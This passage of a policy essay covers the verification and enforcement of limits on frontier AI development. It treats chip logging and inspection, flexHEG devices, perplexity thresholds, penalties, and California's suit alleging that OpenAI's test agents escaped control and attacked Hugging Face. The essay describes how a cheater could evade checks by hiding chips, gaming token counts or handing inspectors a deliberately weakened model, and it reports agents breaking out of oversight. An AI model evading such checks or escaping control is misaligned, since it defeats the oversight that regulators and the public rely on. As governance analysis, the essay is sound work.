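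s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − u(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ/T.

The term 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a chip in the run made at least one copy during the period.

Suppose a developer with a million chips trains a model to twice the limit. Inspectors can detect the violation only in the second half of the run, because the first half looks the same as a legal run. If each chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory every ten days on average, inspectors need to examine about 25 chips every 30 days to have a 90% chance of catching the developer. That number is almost the same whether the illegal half takes 290 days on 10,000 chips or 29 days on 100,000. The developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more chances to pick each one.

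Inspection takes more work as the number of chips in the pool grows, and companies could evade checks on individual owners by each contributing a few chips to a shared run. Shavit therefore also considers treating all the world's chips as if they had one owner. To catch runs of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

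That number is encouraging, but it depends on every relevant chip having the logging firmware. AI chips also run other large calculations, such as climate models, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell these from training. Some chips would have to be exempt, so inspectors could vouch only for the chips the owner let them monitor.

### Checking the chips from outside

Two of Baker and colleagues' methods use devices outside the chip, so inspectors could add some versions to chips that data centres already own. One device is a network tap, which copies the data that chips send to one another. Training a large model requires much more traffic between chips than serving customers does, so heavy traffic in a cluster that is supposed to be serving customers would attract attention.

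The other method uses sensors that measure quantities such as electricity use. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing a site has done, then check whether the declared jobs add up to that total. But if the estimate is accurate only to within 10%, the owner of a site with 100,000 chips could secretly use the equivalent of 10,000 chips, enough to complete the forbidden run in 290 days.

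A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed device that would do some of the inspectors' work continuously. It would place a second processor alongside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor could certify that the chip had not been used in any training run above the limit, and some versions could block such a run.

A rival has to trust the device before it can rely on the device's certificates. In *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider several ways to earn that trust. Adapting existing security chips would be quickest, but manufacturers designed those chips for lower stakes and often rushed them to market. A new joint design would be safer, because each side would have to justify its choices to engineers looking for hidden weaknesses. If the two sides could not work together, each could supply its own processor,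 and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. The two sides would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps with one side's enclosure inside the other's.

Someone would also have to monitor the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest exhaustively testing perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a cheater slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 10,000 compromised devices, enough for the 290-day run, the chance would exceed 99.99%. But a spy who wanted to copy a model's weights might need only one compromised device, which the sample would almost certainly miss.

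### Could a cheat hide a whole data centre?

A registry of chips is the most direct safeguard against hidden sites. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it through every sale. Aarne and Petrie would also register chip factories and data centres. But the registry would have to be very accurate. If a country owned a million chips and inspectors lost track of 1%, the missing 10,000 could complete the forbidden run in 290 days.

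Older chips are a problem for any registry. Shavit estimated in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. These chips will matter less as newer ones outperform them, but that will take years.

A hidden site also needs electricity. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and the rest of the server, 10,000 chips draw about 14 megawatts and 100,000 draw about 140. Satellites would have a good chance of spotting the construction, power lines and cooling equipment for a new 140-megawatt site. A 14-megawatt site could look like an ordinary factory, or a government could put it on a military base that already uses a lot of power. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six main methods.

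People may be harder to conceal. Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. A government could reduce it further by choosing loyal staff and punishing those who talk. Cheats will also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

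Baker and colleagues include interviews with staff and national intelligence among their methods. Interviews might expose inconsistent stories, but they work only if accomplices lie badly, and governments could abuse any improvement in lie detection. Spying doesn't require the other side's consent, but a government that learns of a breach from a spy may be unable to prove it to others without exposing the source.

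### How ready are these methods?

The methods that need the least new technology also give the least certain answers:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and supply records | Missing chips | Older chips that nobody tracked | A basic version could start soon |
| Satellite images and power data | Large hidden sites | Misses small or disguised sites | Usable now as a supplement |
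| Random inspections of logged chips | Forbidden runs at known sites | Needs secure firmware and honest transcripts | Needs research |
| Network taps and flexHEGs | Undeclared work at known sites | Both sides must trust the device | Needs new devices and testing |
| Power sensors | Computing missing from the records | Small errors can hide a large run | Needs research and secure equipment |
| Security features in the chip | What the chip has run | A supplier could build in a secret weakness | Some features are common, but rivals can't yet rely on them |
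| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach | Loyal or frightened staff | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | Hard to prove to others | In use for other weapons |

Some of the technical gaps are basic. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need a way to confirm from network traffic that a cluster ran only the job its owner declared. They call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the verification equipment. In 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still urged the United States to speed up development of such technology. Governments that wanted an agreement within months would therefore have to start with registries, whistleblowers and intelligence, and could not expect these to catch a small, carefully hidden violation.

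### Why limits on computing power weaken

A limit on computing power becomes less useful as algorithms improve, even if everyone obeys it. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that better algorithms bring a 2.8-fold gain each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years. Someone breaking the agreement could then train it in 37 days on 10,000 chips, or in 290 days on fewer than 1,300 chips drawing less than 2 megawatts.

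The parties could not keep lowering the limit indefinitely. Shavit explains that older AI chips and ordinary graphics cards would stay outside the system, so inspectors could not reliably catch runs small enough to use only those. But he argues that the models society most needs time to adapt to will probably be at the frontier, where developers still need huge numbers of chips. That is a good argument for using compute limits to slow the leading developers, but a weaker one for using them to keep a particular dangerous ability permanently out of reach.

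The agreement would have to count all the computation used to train a model, including reinforcement learning. Otherwise, a company could stop pretraining at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, add 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning and call them separate runs, although the model had used 1.4 × 10²⁶ in total. Inspectors might also struggle to identify reinforcement learning, because much of it consists of running a model to produce attempts at tasks, which can look like serving customers.

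A limit on training could miss internal use, because a company that gives 100,000 chips to AI agents working on its next model is not training a model on those chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing and classify it by purpose, such as serving customers, monitoring, or research that improves capabilities. The company would publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of its computing used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%.

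This proposal targets the right thing, but it depends on classifications that are easy to dispute. A company could describe capabilities research as safety research, or rent chips elsewhere without reporting them. If it has promised some customers not to keep their conversations, the auditor couldn't read those either. Dean and Larsen say their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, although they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If a company with a million H100s could hide that much of its computing, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days.

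### Would a limit on perplexity work better?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on what a model has learned instead of the computing its developer used. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely options, its perplexity is 10. If it always predicts the next token with certainty, its perplexity is 1.

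OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. For N tokens, the score is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | preceding text),

and perplexity is e^L. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's measurements use a fixed sample of its internal code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports these scores and the abilities that OpenAI associates with them:

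| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | New abilities that OpenAI can't predict |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a certain level until they can understand and monitor their models better. For example, they might first need a replacement for systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not give a first limit or a starting date (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). OpenAI added in its 30 November essay that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal.

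Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit would still apply if a better pretraining algorithm produced a stronger model from the same chips, because the model's perplexity should fall. But Pachocki admits that the measure has four weaknesses, listed in Mint's *Explained*. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't measure any task people directly care about. It doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, so as models approach it, small drops in perplexity may bring large gains in ability.

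The third and most serious weakness is that models can become much more capable with little change in their scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from reasoning and other improvements after pretraining. If companies had agreed in 2023 to go only slightly beyond GPT-4's score, they could still have built something like GPT-5.2. A change in how OpenAI measured the models may account for some of the flat stretch in scores, but Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the shape of the curve.

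In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using an index that combines many capability tests. Among those built on equally good base models, scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to them, particularly since companies under a limit would put more effort into the methods it doesn't cover.

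Comparing models from different companies is a more manageable problem. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 800. Its score, the average loss per token, is 0.80 if the file is divided into 1,000 tokens, but 1.00 if it is divided into 800 larger ones. A company could therefore make its model look weaker, and safely below the limit, by choosing larger tokens. Scoring by character instead of by token would prevent this, though it would not correct for differences in training data.

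Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and got a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. But Microsoft's AI chief warned that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Limiting perplexity instead of compute could improve the rule, but it would not make a breach much easier to detect, because it would need most of the same inspections. An outside tester can score a model quickly but relies on the developer to hand over the right one. A developer could cheat by submitting an earlier version, adjusting the model to do badly on the test, or keeping a stronger model at another site.

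### Can inspectors check without learning secrets?

Even an honest developer has reasons to resist inspection. Its chips hold model weights that rivals would like to steal, and its transcripts contain its data and training methods. A government may also run military work on the same machines.

Shavit's hashes let a developer commit to a particular set of records without revealing them. If the developer later changes the records, they will no longer match the hash. But someone must eventually check the real data against the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. The developer's records would go in, and the cluster could report only whether the run complied.

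Inspectors can also avoid entering a sensitive building, because AI servers are fairly easy to remove. The owner could take out the storage and send the server to a neutral site. If the agreement limits perplexity, a neutral tester could report only whether a model had crossed that limit.

These methods protect secrets by showing inspectors less, so inspectors must rely more on the equipment that produces the answer. A rival can believe a cluster's report that a run was legal only if the rival's own engineers have examined the hardware and software beforehand. This is especially difficult at military sites. Exempting them would protect their secrets but give a government an obvious place to carry out a forbidden run. A flexHEG that released only a certificate of compliance would suit such a site best, but both governments would first have to trust the device.

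Hardware that can block forbidden training creates a further risk, because whoever controls it might be able to shut down a rival's chips. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This would make abuse harder, but it could also let an ally of the cheating party delay the response.

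## What happens when a commitment is broken?

When an inspector or an insider discovers a breach, somebody still has to act on it. An escalation rule says in advance who must be told, who decides and what follows. The parties need to agree on the rule early, because after a breach the people in charge will be tempted to choose whichever response does them the least harm.

### From a finding to a response

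Suppose a company has promised to keep a new model out of its research for a fixed period. One Monday, an evaluator finds logs showing that a team has used it anyway. A complete rule might work like this:

1. The evaluator records the finding and saves the logs.
2. Within 24 hours, she tells a named officer and a named board member.
3. Within three days, the board member decides whether the team broke the promise. If he makes no decision, everyone treats the breach as confirmed.
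4. Within a week, the company tells the other parties to the commitment what happened, leaving out trade secrets.
5. The team loses access to the model, and the waiting period starts again.
6. Access returns only after the evaluator has confirmed that the new controls work.

Telling two people makes it harder for either to suppress the report. The default in the third step matters even more, because without it the company could avoid a penalty by never deciding.

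Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy contained parts of such a rule. Staff could report a possible breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. Anthropic promised to investigate, to take corrective action in proportion to the breach and to keep the board informed of serious cases. It also planned an outside review of its compliance about once a year. But it set no deadlines for handling a report and did not promise to announce individual breaches. Anthropic chose when to disclose the lapses it did make public, including the tests it had finished three days late.

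OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alerts sets a deadline and a default, both of which Anthropic's procedure lacked. However, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often told outsiders about their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

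### Why start with a small penalty?

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared forests, pastures and irrigation water for generations without exhausting them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that most of them used graduated penalties. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone cutting grass out of season might demand a little cash and saké. Serious or repeated offences brought heavier penalties, and in the worst cases the village could expel the offender.

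A small penalty can deter more than an extreme one because people are more willing to impose it. Suppose a company would gain 10 by cheating. If its rivals threaten a penalty of 1,000 but there is only a 0.5% chance they will impose it, the expected penalty is 5, so the company still expects to gain by cheating. If they threaten a penalty of 25 and there is a 60% chance they will impose it, the expected penalty is 15, which is more than the company would gain.

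An agreement with graduated penalties is also more likely to survive false alarms. If an honest company has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, an agreement that ends at the first alarm has a 54% chance of lasting a year. If it ends only at the third alarm, the chance is 98%. Graduated penalties also leave a company that has committed a minor breach with something to lose, so it has a reason not to commit a major one.

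Graduated penalties lose these advantages if the first breach could decide the race. Someone who grazes an extra cow can pay a fine and follow the rules again next season, but a company that gains a lead its rivals can't close has no reason to care about the second penalty. A rich company may also treat small fines as a routine expense. Graduated penalties therefore suit late reports and missed tests better than a secret training run.

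### Who inside the company can impose a cost?

A board has the formal power to dismiss a chief executive who breaks a promise. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The episode showed that a board can lose a confrontation if staff and investors side with the chief executive, although this dispute was not about a pause clause.

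OpenAI has changed its structure since then. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the commercial company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made such a committee part of a binding agreement when he cleared the restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico.

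The foundation's independence is in doubt because almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure took effect. The Economic Security Project says the EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Bonta to examine whether the foundation guards well enough against conflicts of interest.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar power. Its trustees hold no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed the trust to elect a majority of the board. The trust could replace directors who ignored a breach, but only if the trustees learned of it. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

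Employees often know about a breach first. They can resign, as the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team did, but someone who leaves quietly tells outsiders little. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage critical risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Most other employees have no such protection under SB 53. California's suit against OpenAI accuses the company of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

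### What Anthropic's stock listing changes

Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, so its managers can see within minutes how investors react to a delay. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that before the listing, the company repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Its prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

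The listing also makes false statements riskier for the company. American securities law forbids misleading investors about facts that matter to them, and shareholders of a listed company can usually sue as a group without each proving that they relied on the statement. If Anthropic falsely announced that it had kept its 14-day wait, and its shares fell after the truth came out, shareholders could have a case. Their case would be much weaker if the company had only given a vague assurance that it takes safety seriously, because courts tend to dismiss such statements as puffery.

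But securities law protects investors, not the public. If a broken promise never hurt the share price, shareholders would have no loss to sue over. The warnings in the prospectus also protect Anthropic, since investors can't easily claim that it hid a conflict it had described to them.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In an unlisted company they need 2% of the shares, which would be worth $10 billion if the company were worth $500 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Listing therefore lets far more people sue, although Delaware courts give directors wide latitude as long as they are informed and have no personal conflict of interest.

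### How does law make a voluntary promise enforceable?

Regulators can apply consumer-protection law to AI companies without a special AI statute. It works best on claims about what a company is doing now, because those are true or false when the company makes them. If a company says "we monitor every test", a regulator can look for a test that nobody monitored. A promise about next year is harder to enforce, because the company can say it was sincere and later changed its mind.

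The Federal Trade Commission also usually escalates in steps. For a first deception, it generally obtains an order, often lasting 20 years. A company that violates the order can then face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The commission opened an industry-wide investigation after the Hugging Face attack, but Myrow (2026) points out in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that such inquiries can take years.

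Newer laws deal with safety frameworks directly:

| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Dates | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
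| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework. A company that ignored its framework while claiming to follow it could therefore violate the law in two ways.

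The American fines are small compared with the sums at stake. If skipping a safeguard lets a company avoid a month's delay that would cost it $1 billion, and it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to make skipping the safeguard unprofitable on average. SB 53's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion.

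The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which may worry the developer more than a fine. The Commission has approved a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show how they meet their legal duties. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has the same duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

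Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 he filed a 31-page complaint in San Francisco Superior Court (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). Reuters reports that this was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. A public-interest nonprofit had already sued OpenAI over Hugging Face on 29 September (Atkins, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, 2026).

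According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. About 700 agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days. California also alleges that agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

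IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It explains that this is OpenAI's own count of such cases, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

The suit makes two claims. The first is that the allegedly misleading statements and the unauthorised access to other organisations' systems violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, because the danger that unsafe testing posed to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighed its social value.

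Neither is a direct claim for penalties under SB 53. One possible reason is that the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the attack.

The deception claim tests whether a court will hold an AI company to what it said about safety. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the company promised constant oversight, that admission will be hard to explain. But California still has to identify the statements and show that they were likely to mislead people. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. It is a less familiar use of the law, though California courts have read nuisance broadly before. In 2017 an appeal court held three paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for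 use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. The complaint about being singled out is a weak answer to the first claim, because other companies' failures can't make OpenAI's statements true. Bonta had also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

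The two sides also disagree about the investigation. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Pusateri told Myrow the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face one.

According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), California wants the court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure testing environments, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. But the court could count violations very differently. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing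 of pelvic mesh, based on some 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

The court order may matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Rivals can't obtain such an account themselves and would benefit from it, but a settlement could keep much of it private. The suit came four months after the attack, and any judgment will come much later, too slow for rivals that are only months apart.

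### Would legal penalties make companies promise less?

Amodei wants Congress to replace some of these voluntary promises with duties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess the dangers of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests.
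- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to admit them and give them employee-like access.
- **A speed limit.** The wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve later ones would become compulsory.
- **Pacing.** The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The main argument from Anthropic's CEO is that a single company can endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He made a milder version of the argument in 2025, when he wrote that companies might lose their incentive to disclose safety information as models became more powerful (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

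Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, which would leave room for SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Companies would remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they obeyed every new rule. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

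Anthropic has lobbied for a bill that, according to Tom's Hardware, would give independent evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department if they found an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as a biological weapon, a major cyberattack or a loss of control. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the model's release. The rule would cover only dangers on the scale of $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or injured.

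This rule has a deadline, a named recipient and a neutral judge, which most company procedures lack. But halting a release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which began during internal testing. Only the commerce secretary could order a company to stop releasing a model, so a reluctant secretary could block the whole process.

The usual objection to legal penalties is that they punish companies for having made promises. Suppose a precise safety promise is worth $30 million to a company in goodwill, and the company has a 5% chance of breaking it, perhaps by accident. A fine of $1 million adds an expected cost of $50,000, so the company still makes the promise. A fine of $1.5 billion adds $75 million, more than the promise is worth, so the company's lawyers will tell it to write "we aim to" instead. Fines large enough to deter a serious breach are therefore also the most likely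 to discourage clear promises.

Karnofsky gave a related warning before he led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), he compared early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases to find its faults and improve it. He feared that premature regulation could be badly designed and obstruct that progress. A company that faces a fine for every fault in its first commitments may prefer not to publish any.

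There is little evidence yet on how often the threat of penalties leads developers to drop their commitments. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing is consistent with the law having prompted the decision, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and SB 53's fines are small enough that they probably weren't decisive.

The objection applies mainly to laws such as SB 53 that enforce what a company has chosen to write. It applies much less to Amodei's principles, because if Congress imposed a 60-day wait, a company could not avoid it by promising less. Ordinary liability also reduces what a company gains by promising nothing, since a company that causes harm through carelessness can be sued whether or not it promised to be careful. Legislators could also punish concealment more heavily than the breach, so that a company that made an ambitious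 promise and reported its own failure would face a smaller penalty than one that hid its failure.

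## Can competitors lawfully agree to slow down together?

If Congress imposed a waiting period, every American developer would have to observe it. Without such a law, a company unwilling to slow down alone needs an agreement with its rivals, and antitrust law may forbid that agreement.

### A scheme for pausing together

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a detailed plan for such an agreement in 2023. It has five steps:

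1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
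5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

An ordinary pause clause gives a developer a reason to hide a failed test. The third step weakens that reason, because the developer's rivals have to stop too.

The drawback is that everyone pauses more often. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, independently of the others. A company that pauses only for its own failures has a 10% chance of pausing that year. Under the joint scheme the chance is 41%, and a careful company may have to pause because a careless one failed.

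Alaga and Schuett want the scheme to apply only in rare cases, but they do not specify how dangerous a model must be or which models count as "similar". Companies would probably argue most about these two points, since a developer that wanted to continue could claim that its model had a different design.

The scheme comes in four versions, each of which repairs a weakness in the one before:

| Version | What it repairs | What can still go wrong |
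|---|---|---|
| Public pressure on each developer | Gives a developer some reason to pause | A developer can ignore the pressure, and none knows whether its rivals will follow |
| Agreement among developers | Each has a promise that the others will pause too | Developers may still judge their own models leniently |
| One auditor for all of them | The same outsider tests every member's models | A company can refuse to join |
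| Legal duty to test and pause | No developer under that law can opt out | Legislators must act, and foreign developers may be exempt |

### What the companies offered in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 people from frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Another signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

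On 12 September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day, but they agreed to do much less than they endorsed.

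| Who | What they promised to do | What they wanted others to do |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, July | Nothing | The US government should support work on tools for pacing |
| Amodei, 12 September | Admit embedded evaluators | Companies should agree on standards and limits, with government help |
| Altman, 12 September | Admit embedded evaluators | The federal government should set consistent safety requirements |
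| Musk, 12 September | Nothing specific | He endorsed Amodei's call, writing "Dario is right" |
| OpenAI, 30 November | Publish its progress on perplexity | Developers should adopt shared limits |

OpenAI made its November proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, and these would loosen as safeguards improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they want to limit intelligence itself because people might lose control even of a system that shared their goals perfectly.

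Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability, but more than three years later it has still not proposed a number for the cap.

None of these promises limits how fast a company's models may improve. Anthropic came closest in an essay on recursive self-improvement, where it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This is weaker than a promise, but Anthropic may have had good legal reasons for wording it as an expectation.

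### Why safety is a poor defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI policy, points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court might therefore treat it as an illegal limit on output.

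Even under the rule of reason, a safety justification might not make a pause lawful. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the Sherman Act does not let an industry argue that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

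The law also discourages the features that would make a joint pause credible. A written commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties would all help prove an agreement between the companies. Felstead sees little legal risk in the first version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, because each company decides for itself, but serious risk in the second. The third is easier to defend because each company signs a contract only with the auditor, though one company's failed test still stops another's work. The fourth largely removes the problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

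Even a public offer can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive described on a call with investors how it would end a price war with its only competitor. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. A chief executive who announced "we will wait 60 days if OpenAI does" would have a much better motive but would be making a similar kind of offer. In an assurance game, companies need to hear such offers from one another.

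### Which kinds of cooperation are safest?

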